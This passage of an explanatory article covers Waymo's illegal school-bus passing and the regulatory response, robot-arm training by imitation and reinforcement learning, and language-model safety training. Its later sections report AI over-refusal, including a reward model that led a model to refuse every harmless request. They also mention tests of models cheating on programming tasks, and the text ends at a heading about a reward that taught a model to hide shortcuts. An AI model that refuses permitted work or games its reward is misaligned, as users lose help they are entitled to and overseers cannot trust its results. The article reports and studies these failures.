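NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video and other evidence to reconstruct a later case that involved a person as well as the software. Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped in Austin with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

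The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus before the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped correctly, then drove on after the worker wrongly answered "No". The NTSB hasn't explained why the worker gave that answer, what the worker could see, or how much weight the software gave the answer.

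A calculation with invented numbers shows why one answer may not be enough. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

Waiting a little longer or asking a second worker is a small burden compared with a 16% chance of driving past children. The software could also require the car's own sensors to confirm that the stop arms have folded before the car moves.

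Remote workers didn't prevent the harm in the Cruise case either. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise released with Exponent's, found interview notes in which two remote contractors said the car had moved after the impact. One said they could "see and hear bumps" as it happened. The firm couldn't interview the contractors to confirm this. The dragging lasted about seven seconds, which left very little time for a remote worker to understand the scene and intervene.

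### Matching the fix to the failure

A missing rule is the easiest of these problems to fix, because developers can add the rule as soon as they know what is missing, though they often find out from an accident. Before the November update, Waymo's software had no effective rule that put staying stopped for an active school bus ahead of clearing the way for it. Waymo has said that the update changed this priority, but has not said whether engineers wrote either behavior by hand or trained it. Cruise's software lacked a rule against moving after any contact with a person.

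In the Cruise collision, the software also misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and applied the existing rule for side impacts. More rules of the same kind would have the same weakness, since each depends on classifying the scene correctly. Developers could improve perception by oversampling people lying on the ground in training and testing. They could also choose responses that remain safe when the classification is wrong.

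On January 12, Waymo's car stopped for a school bus as the law requires, then drove on after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Training the car on more school buses might have made the question unnecessary. If the car still needs remote help, the remedy is to improve what remote workers see, how they are trained, and what the car does when their answer conflicts with its sensors.

Waymo hasn't said publicly which of these problems explains the other incidents after the update. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was evaluating each incident and had already added some fixes, according to The Verge. Peña also said Waymo was working with the Austin district to "collect data on different lighting patterns and different conditions". That data would help with misread signals, but Waymo hasn't said whether it uses the data for training, testing or writing rules. Wendy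 Ju of Cornell Tech, who studies how people interact with robots, told The Verge that "it's hard to know what to design around" without some understanding of everything that might happen.

The Austin district proposed keeping Waymo's cars off the road during school pickup and drop-off times, a broader rule that would work without a diagnosis. This would have prevented all three kinds of failure during those hours, but Waymo would have had to cancel rides. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

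### What regulators knew by December 2026

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The inquiry will also examine what caused the incidents. NHTSA has not yet found that the fix was inadequate.

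The update may have reduced violations even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while roughly 35 school weeks passed between the update and the new inquiry. Even if violations per week had fallen by 70%, more of them would have come after the update than before it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so the actual change can't be calculated from public figures.

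Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, changes made after the recall may have improved the cars' behavior during 2026. But a car can pass a stopped school bus without being cited, as happened on September 22, 2025, in the first incident that Waymo traced to the faulty release. Waymo found that incident through its own monitoring.

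The NTSB was still investigating the Austin incidents in November. Its preliminary account of what happened on January 12, released in March, doesn't give a probable cause.

On November 30, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second problem resembles the school bus violations because in both, a car drove on when it should have kept waiting, but that doesn't show they had the same cause.

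### Are Waymo's cars better than people around school buses?

In December 2025, Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios. After the January incidents, Peña said the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and repeated that they were "superior to human drivers", Blad reports.

Human drivers set a low standard. An association of state school transportation directors estimates from surveys that drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year nationwide. On January 12, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. But comparing Waymo with human drivers requires the share of encounters in which each fails to stop. According to Waymo's recall report, its Safety Board reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the report includes neither those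 rates nor Waymo's own.

The evidence about crashes is stronger. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. Michigan Public reports that two independent analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer overall. But these figures cover all driving, and they are weak evidence about how the cars behave around school buses, because a car can illegally pass many stopped buses without hitting anyone. Cameras on Austin's buses have recorded violations by both human drivers and Waymo's cars. Dividing each group's violations by the number of times its cars met a stopped bus would compare them directly.

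## Robot arms that learn from demonstrations, trial and error, and corrections

A robot arm that drops a carrot can try again, so researchers can let arms fail thousands of times, which nobody would accept from a robotaxi. That makes arms easier to use for comparing imitation with RL on the same task. Many recent arms run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually adapt a VLA to a new task by training it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested whether RL prepares the same model for unfamiliar conditions better than imitation does.

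### Perfect demonstrations and imperfect practice

The model was OpenVLA, which is built around a language model with seven billion parameters. In simulation, it had to pick up a named object from a table and put it on a plate. Training used 16 objects and 16 tables and varied where things stood.

Liu and colleagues trained the imitation policy on up to 64,000 demonstrations from a motion planner (software that computes a path for the arm). Success stopped improving at about 16,000, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so they used the policy trained on 16,000 for the comparison. The RL policy started from only 140 demonstrations and then practiced in the simulator. It earned a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it, with no penalties. The demonstrations roughly halved the practice it needed but made little difference to its final performance,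 so most of what it learned about this task came from practice.

On unseen objects and tables, RL did 42.6% better than imitation, but it was already ahead in familiar conditions. Liu and colleagues call the two comparable there, though their detailed results show 93.8% success for RL and 78.1% for imitation. The last two columns of the table adjust for this lead by dividing each policy's score by its own score in familiar conditions.

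| Test | Imitation | RL | Imitation: share of familiar score kept | RL: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New tables | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong textures laid over object, plate and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
| Strong noise over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New positions for object and plate | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
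| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

RL helped most when the object moved or the arm started from a new pose, and moderately with new objects. It did not clearly help with changes in appearance, which reduced both policies' success rates by similar proportions. Liu and colleagues suspect that neither method makes a policy robust to visual changes beyond those in its training.

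They attribute the large gains to the fact that the planner never fails. Its demonstrations go straight to the object and grasp it, so none of them shows a failed grasp or how to recover from one. When the object moved during an attempt, the imitation policy carried on despite the error. The RL policy had missed many times during training and earned its reward after a miss only if it tried again, so it had learned to correct itself. This would also explain why another 48,000 demonstrations didn't help, since they contained no recoveries either.

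Liu and colleagues say only that this cause is likely, and they did not test demonstrations that include recoveries. Their experiment therefore shows that flawless demonstrations prepare a policy badly for its own mistakes, but not that imitation can't teach recovery. Policies also often got stuck when trained on the planner's recordings, which included many steps in which the arm barely moved. Removing these steps, about a third of the total, greatly reduced the problem.

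Human demonstrators vary more than a motion planner and sometimes fumble, so the gap might be smaller with human data. The study also covers only picking and placing, and none of it ran on a real robot.

### Recording the recoveries

Demonstrations can include recoveries if the policy is allowed to make mistakes while an expert is available. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, does this in a loop:

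1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches, including those its own errors lead to.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best.

Suppose the first policy closes its gripper two centimeters to the left of the carrot, a state that doesn't appear in the original demonstrations. The expert labels this state "open, move right", and the next policy trains on that label. Because the new examples come from the policy's own behavior, they address the compounding errors of ordinary cloning.

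On a real arm, step 3 is difficult because people struggle to name the correct motor command for a recorded image. Step 2 can be dangerous because the policy stays in control while it makes its mistake. In a variant called human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when something goes wrong, and the recording of the takeover becomes a new demonstration. This can prevent damage if the person notices the mistake in time. Neither version produces demonstrations of recovery from situations that the policy doesn't reach during training, so an emergency that occurs once in a million attempts will almost certainly be missing from the data.

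HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), combines takeovers with RL. It stores demonstrations and corrections alongside the robot's own attempts and trains on all of them with a reward for success. A correction gives the policy one way to recover from a mistake, but the policy can still learn a faster one. On real robots, HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success within 1 to 2.5 hours of training. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the same approach on five real tasks. Training for each task starts with 20 successful demonstrations, and then the arm practices while a person corrects it.

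*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar combination to a much larger model at the company Physical Intelligence. The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. The model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of each task. It then improved through rounds of a method called RECAP.

In each round, the robots attempt the task and people label every attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake. The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for finishing successfully, and a large penalty for failing. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come. For a successful attempt, this total is minus the number of steps left. The prediction drops when the robot makes a mistake.

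RECAP uses these predictions to mark each recorded action as positive (better than a threshold) or negative (worse), except that operators' corrections are always marked positive. The policy then learns by imitation from all the data, including the bad actions, with the mark as an extra text input, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot is at work, this input is always positive, so the policy produces the kind of action marked positive in training and can learn from failed attempts without copying them.

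Training on the robots' own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of espressos and mixed laundry items completed per hour, compared with training the same model on demonstrations alone. It also roughly halved the failure rate on these tasks. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except mixed laundry, and the system once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Amin and colleagues used no corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts, so the 50% rise in items completed per hour came from RL. For the boxes, each round included 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers. The number of boxes completed per hour doubled after two rounds, but the researchers ran no comparison without takeovers, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from RL and how much from corrections. They see takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes. Interrupting a robot is disruptive, operators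 are inconsistent, and a correction does little to improve qualities such as speed.

They also tried to remove one specific mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. They started every attempt with the shirt in a position that the policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The policy learned through RL, but the result also depended on scenario oversampling, because the researchers chose a starting position that produced the mistake. They could do so because the mistake was common and they knew about it. A mistake that happens once in 100,000 attempts would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in those 1,200 attempts.

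### Practice in simulation, demonstrations from reality

Real robots are slow, and people have to reset the scene after each attempt. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, moved the practice into simulation and used real demonstrations to keep the policy suited to the real arm. For each of four tabletop tasks, they recorded 20 to 50 human demonstrations and generated 1,000 more in simulation. The policy first imitated both sets. It then practiced in simulation to minimize

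L = L_RL + β · L_imitation

where L_RL is the RL loss, L_imitation is the imitation loss on the real demonstrations only, and β sets its weight. Without the second term, a policy can adapt to quirks of the simulator and lose what it learned about real images. BC-SAC, Waymo's combination of imitation and RL, has a similar objective, but there the recordings and the simulator describe the same traffic.

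The table gives average success on a real arm for OpenVLA and for π0.5, a predecessor of Amin and colleagues' model.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitation, real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, then RL in simulation | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Simulated demonstrations added 31 and 19 percentage points, and RL added another 24 and 20. On picking and placing with π0.5, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% when the policy trained entirely in simulation, without real demonstrations. When the researchers skipped the initial imitation stage and started with RL, the policy never learned the task.

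In one experiment, Shi and colleagues tested whether recordings can replace practice. They trained a policy with RL in simulation, recorded it at work, and had π0.5 imitate those recordings along with the same real demonstrations. On opening a drawer, this raised success from 10% to 20%, while practicing directly raised it to 65% with a similar amount of simulated experience, so better demonstrations weren't enough for that task. But on picking and placing, imitating such recordings reached 75%, close to the 81% from practice. They tested one trained policy per condition, and the main drawer results come from 20 trials each, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

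The performance of the policy with RL also dropped the least when the real arm was given new objects or started from a shifted and rotated pose. This agrees with the simulation results of Liu and colleagues, whose RL procedure Shi and colleagues used for OpenVLA.

### A limit on violations instead of a fixed penalty

The rewards in these experiments concern whether the robot finishes its task. Even RECAP's failure penalty is the same for spilled coffee as for running out of time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a policy with a separate measure of safety. A simulated mobile robot with an arm had to find an object in a home, pick one up, or do both. The researchers drew on 150,000 generated interiors and included five kinds of hazard:

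- tight corners where the robot gets stuck or keeps colliding
- obstacles it has seen but that are now out of view
- fragile items crowded around the target
- precariously placed objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each violation adds 1 to a safety cost. Instead of subtracting this cost from the reward at a fixed rate, the researchers put a limit b on its average:

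maximize J_reward(θ), subject to J_cost(θ) ≤ b

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and the two J's are the expected totals over an attempt. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem that ordinary RL can handle:

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_reward(θ) − λ · (J_cost(θ) − b)

The multiplier λ works as a penalty per violation that changes during training. It rises when the average cost is above the limit, which penalizes violations more heavily, and falls when the cost is below the limit, which lets the policy give more weight to the task.

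For the search task, a policy trained only to succeed had an average cost of about 11.6, and Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of that, or 2.3. Suppose λ moves by 0.01 for each unit of excess cost. At a cost of 11.6, λ rises by 0.093 per update, and it continues to rise until the average cost falls to 2.3. If the cost then drops to 1.3, λ falls by 0.01. The designers choose how many violations to tolerate, and training finds the penalty that meets that limit, whereas the ACAS X team had to search for suitable penalties over nine rounds of tuning. The limit is still a human judgment, but a number of collisions per attempt is easier to interpret than the amount of task reward to subtract for each collision.

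The table shows the success rate and the average safety cost per attempt.

| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43%, cost 13.5 | 86%, cost 10.3 | 14%, cost 14.0 |
| Imitation, then RL for the task alone | 82%, cost 12.4 | 91%, cost 7.1 | 61%, cost 43.4 |
| The same, with safety costs subtracted from the reward | 75%, cost 4.8 | 92%, cost 7.5 | 45%, cost 18.2 |
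| SafeVLA | 87%, cost 1.9 | 93%, cost 0.4 | 64%, cost 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA's safety cost was 84% lower than that of a policy trained with RL for the task alone. It was 66% lower than that of the policy that had the costs in its reward, and SafeVLA also succeeded more often than that policy. The team also tried several fixed penalties, but none that met the cost limit had as high a success rate as the adjustable one. The Lagrangian method also trains with a penalty at any given moment, so its advantage must come from how it sets and changes the penalty's size.

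The choice of training scenes mattered about as much. Zhang and colleagues kept the Lagrangian method but repeated the search-task training in single rooms without the special hazards. The safety cost rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than that of the policy trained among hazards with costs included in its reward. Success fell from 87% to 65%. The robot also got less practice moving between rooms, so the missing hazards may not explain the whole difference.

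### Unfamiliar scenes and impossible tasks

Changing colors, lighting and materials raised the trained policy's safety cost but left it far below that of a policy trained by RL for the task alone. In the search task, all the changes together raised the cost from 1.9 to 3.2, above the limit of 2.3 used in training. New colors alone raised the cost of picking up objects from 0.4 to 1.8. The policy therefore stayed within the limit only in scenes like those in training. The tests changed how the homes looked but kept the same kinds of hazard, so they are weak evidence of how the policy would handle new dangers.

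A more demanding test gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. The robot trained with RL on the task alone had an average cost of 71.7, because it kept colliding with things while making no progress. The imitation policy had a cost of 14.6, and SafeVLA only 2.2. SafeVLA's robot typically explored cautiously for a while and then mostly stopped moving. This is the study's best result in unfamiliar situations, but it depends on stopping being safe, which is usually true for an indoor robot but not for a car in a traffic lane.

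Zhang and colleagues also say that SafeVLA eliminates attempts with a cost above 10, which they treat as the long tail of risk. The correlations they report between cost and success imply a test set of about 190 attempts. Even if none of those had a cost above 10, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6%, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three.

The limit applies to an average, which is a poor safeguard against rare harm. A robot that knocks a knife onto someone's foot once in 1,000 attempts adds 0.001 to an average that is allowed to reach 2.3. Hitting someone with the knife counts the same as brushing against a wall. The method allows a separate limit for each kind of hazard, but checking that knives fall less than once in 10,000 attempts would take 30,000 attempts without a fall.

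Later work addresses this weakness. *VLSA* (2025) argues that RL treats safety as a soft objective, and adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot is working, with no extra training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate from images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. The policy pursues its task when it can and focuses on recovering when danger is close, so a large task reward can't make it take extra risk. Across five benchmarks, the method cut the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to predict the safety costs of actions before the robot takes them. All three still need people to decide what counts as unsafe.

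### Training a planner on verified rules

Safety rules are easier to write for a robot's step-by-step plan than for the movements of its arm. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write such plans in four simplified domains, including stacking blocks and loading a ferry. A rule might be that nothing may ever rest on a fragile block.

A conventional planner first solved problems under these rules, and a checking program discarded any invalid plans. The model learned to imitate the plans that passed, then trained with RL on its own plans, with rewards based on the same kind of formal checking. The demonstrations taught it to write valid plans, and the checker let it learn from mistakes that the demonstrations did not contain.

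Fan and colleagues report that the trained models planned more safely on new problems than much larger general-purpose models. They call this safety generalization across domains, but by their definition the new problems come from the same collection of domains as the training problems. The checker can only enforce rules that people have written. A valid plan also doesn't guarantee safe execution, because an arm can follow every step and still knock something over while moving.

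### How little of the evidence concerns rare harm

Most of these experiments measure task failure, but a robot can succeed at its task while causing harm. Shi and colleagues judged attempts only by whether the robot completed the task, so an attempt could count as a success even if the arm hit something on its way to the drawer. Liu and colleagues rewarded only grasping and placing. *VLA-Stem* (2026) likewise argues that Amin and colleagues' method improves task completion without treating safe execution as a central aim.

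SafeVLA measures harm, but mostly harm that happens often. The imitation policy it started from averaged between 10 and 14 violations per attempt, so safety training had plenty of examples to learn from. The paper's only evidence from real hardware is a demonstration of one pick-up task. The robot avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but the paper reports no failure rate for the demonstration.

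The real-robot tests are also far too small to measure rare harm. Shi and colleagues ran 164 trials for each training method and model. Even if they had recorded every collision and found none, the true rate could have been as high as 1.8%. At that rate, a household robot that made 50 such movements a day would hit something almost daily.

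## Examples, rewards and written rules in language model training

Robot arms trained with reinforcement learning (RL) handled moved objects better than arms trained on flawless demonstrations. Researchers have argued about whether the same is true of language models, which developers first train on huge amounts of text and then adapt with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), RL or both.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. For a jack, a 6 and two 4s, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 is correct under the training rule, but the test rule requires something like (11 − 6) × 4 + 4. In the navigation task,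 the model followed written directions through city streets. It moved by compass direction in training but had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

The researchers started with SFT on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. In RL, a checking program scored each answer, and the model could use the program's feedback to try again. The table shows performance under the changed rules, measured by games solved in the card task and correct individual steps in the navigation task.

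| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More SFT made the model worse at every task and left it almost unable to navigate with the new commands. RL improved it on every task, but only modestly in the card game, where the model still failed about 85% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that narrow SFT does damage than that RL teaches transferable rules. RL's gains were larger when only the appearance changed. In unfamiliar cities, navigation performance rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

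Part of RL's advantage came from the repeated attempts. RL raised the model's score under the new rule by six percentage points when the model had ten attempts per card game, but by only half a point when it had one. RL also depended on the initial SFT. Without it, the model rambled, the checker found no answer to reward, and every run failed. Too much SFT was also harmful, because RL could not then undo the model's overfitting to the training rule.

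### Varying the demonstrations

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor generalization after supervised fine-tuning to the demonstrations rather than the training method. If jacks count as 10 in every card-game example, a model can learn to answer correctly without using the stated rule.

They tested this explanation with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The two Sokoban models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the prompt called for numbers instead, but the scoring program still accepted only the original words. The models succeeded 93% and 90% of the time, so they could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the new instructions.

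Lin and colleagues then changed the training data in two ways. They varied the instructions, using random words for the four directions in each Sokoban example and several values for the face cards. They also added worked reasoning, so the model learned to imitate the steps toward an answer as well as the answer. The table gives success rates for the Qwen model.

| Training | Sokoban, new symbols for commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 | Five cards instead of four |
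|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 84% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 22% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| RL after brief SFT | 55% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on every test for this model. For the Llama model, RL did better only with five cards, at 37% against 23% for SFT.

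Varied instructions alone raised success only from 6% to 7% on the card rule Chu and colleagues used, although Lin and colleagues say that such instructions resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Nearly all of the improvement came from worked reasoning, probably because the new rule also introduced numbers that were missing from the training examples.

Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from another model trained with RL on the same tasks, sampling 16 solutions per question and keeping the correct ones. SFT therefore passed on skills that RL had developed, much as recordings of an RL policy improved a robot arm's picking and placing. The RL runs were also a fairly weak comparison, since none in the main results used varied instructions and the Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had practiced. Even so, the study shows that a model's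 failure after SFT can come from what its demonstrations leave out. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also tries to narrow the gap with RL by changing the data, in this case by filtering the training examples of models that process images.

Neither of the two main studies tests dangerous situations. In their tasks, a wrong sum causes no harm and a program can check every answer. The prompt also states the new rule, whereas a model facing an unfamiliar danger usually has to recognize for itself that its usual response is wrong.

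### Safety examples and safety rewards

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared the effects of SFT and RL on the safety of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tested whether the models complied with harmful requests.

The same safety examples had very different effects on different models. Training on STAR-1, a collection of worked safety examples, raised the safety score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite had less room to improve because it started with a higher score, but the DeepSeek-based model ended with the higher score.

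Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suited the DeepSeek-based model because DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's responses. They found that the DeepSeek-based model assigned higher probabilities than Granite did to the least predictable words in the examples. This fits their explanation, but a direct test would train Granite on the same lessons written in its own style.

The RL runs used the prompts from STAR-1, but the model wrote its own responses and a separate reward model scored them. In the table, AttaQ measures how harmless the responses to adversarial questions are, AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, and AIME24 is a mathematics test that shows whether safety training damaged reasoning.

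| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-based, original | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

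RL had the best scores in this table, but the choice of examples mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing SafeChain, another set of safety examples, with STAR-1 raised Qwen3's AttaQ score by 0.29, while replacing SFT with RL raised it by a further 0.03. RL also depends on data, because its reward model learned from other people's judgments.

None of these benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, so some of the safety gains may come from excess caution.

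A Google DeepMind comparison also suggests that examples can account for most of a model's safety behavior. The company's interpretability team applied only SFT to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models behaved much like the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as RL. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and opportunities to cheat on a programming task. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other model families. Gemini's later training changed these behaviors little, but RL may still be able to change them.

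Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that when SFT causes a bad behavior, deleting the examples that show it often works badly as a fix. Many SFT examples come from an older "teacher" model, and the new model can pick up the teacher's habits from examples that don't visibly contain them. For some behaviors, including confusion about dates, having a different teacher answer a small set of prompts removed the behavior, but deleting those prompts did not. Developers who use a model to write demonstrations therefore need to check how that model behaves elsewhere, as well as what it wrote.

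Safety behavior can also wear away when developers later train a model for something else, even on harmless data. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that RL on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, maintained or improved safety while improving reasoning. Their theory treats each response as following one of several paths, r. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the best policy chooses a path with probability

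p(r) = p_original(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where g(r) is the path's chance of producing a correct answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If success is unrelated to safety, average safety doesn't change. But a small connection can have a large effect. Suppose 1% of paths are unsafe, and these succeed 60% of the time while the safe ones succeed 50% of the time. With β at 0.1, training raises the unsafe share to about 2.7%. The guarantee therefore depends on a reward that never favors unsafe behavior, which is easier to arrange for arithmetic than for an agent that can take shortcuts.

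### Turning written rules into a reward

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that lets developers write safety rules in words and train a model on them with RL. The method starts from a policy that sorts requests into three groups. The model should help with harmless requests, briefly refuse requests such as those for criminal advice, and respond with empathy to people who talk about harming themselves, without giving them methods.

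The researchers break the policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for a response is

R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i · φ_i

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness, φ_i is mostly the grader's probability for statement i, and w_i is the weight of that statement.

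To set the weights, the researchers generate four responses to each prompt and use the rules to rank them. For a request that the model should refuse, one response is an ideal refusal, two have flaws, and one contains the forbidden content. For each pair of responses with different ranks, the fitting procedure minimizes

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

Suppose a judgmental refusal has a total reward of 2.0 and a polite one has 1.5. The loss is 1.5, and it reaches zero only when the polite refusal's reward is at least 1 higher than the judgmental one's. The fit takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labeled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader's judgments about individual statements were 94% accurate, compared with 44% for the smallest.

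These rules influence the model through the reward during training. Unlike the hand-written rules in aircraft and cars, they are not enforced once the model is in use, so the model can still break them.

Mu and colleagues compared a model trained only to be helpful, one also trained on human ratings of safety, and one trained with the rule-based reward. The table shows the results, as judged by people who knew the policy well.

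| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with the rule-based reward had the best combined score, 97.1 against 91.7 for the model trained on human ratings, but that score weights safety and avoiding needless refusals equally. The model trained on human ratings was safer. On 790 unsafe requests from a public collection of conversations, it produced forbidden content 0.2% to 1.2% of the time, depending on the automatic judge, compared with 4% to 5% for the rule-based model.

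The choice between the models depends on how bad each kind of error is. The model trained with the rule-based reward made 12.3 fewer needless refusals per 100 harmless requests than the model trained on human ratings, but gave 2.7 more unsafe responses per 100 unsafe requests. If one request in 100 is unsafe and these rates apply, the rule-based model is better unless an unsafe response is more than about 450 times as bad as a needless refusal. The true break-even figure is probably lower, because many of the harmless test requests were ones that models tend to mistake for harmful.

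The first model trained on the human ratings had failed more severely, refusing every harmless request in the test. The researchers had asked raters to collect varied responses, but only a third of the harmless requests came with an example of a bad refusal. As a result, the ratings contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data caused this problem despite making up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers added bad refusals by hand and used the corrected model in the comparison above.

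The aircraft networks that alerted in every encounter had a similar problem, but here the training data had too few examples of excess caution rather than too many emergencies. The rule-based reward avoids the problem because the grader penalizes each needless refusal when it occurs.

The result also depends on demonstrations, because the researchers first trained the model on the ideal responses with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When they kept this SFT but removed the rule-based reward, safety improved only moderately over the helpful model. A model trained with the reward but without the SFT was safe but refused more harmless requests. The reward therefore produced most of the safety improvement, and the demonstrations helped reduce unnecessary refusals.

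### A reward that taught a model to hide shortcuts

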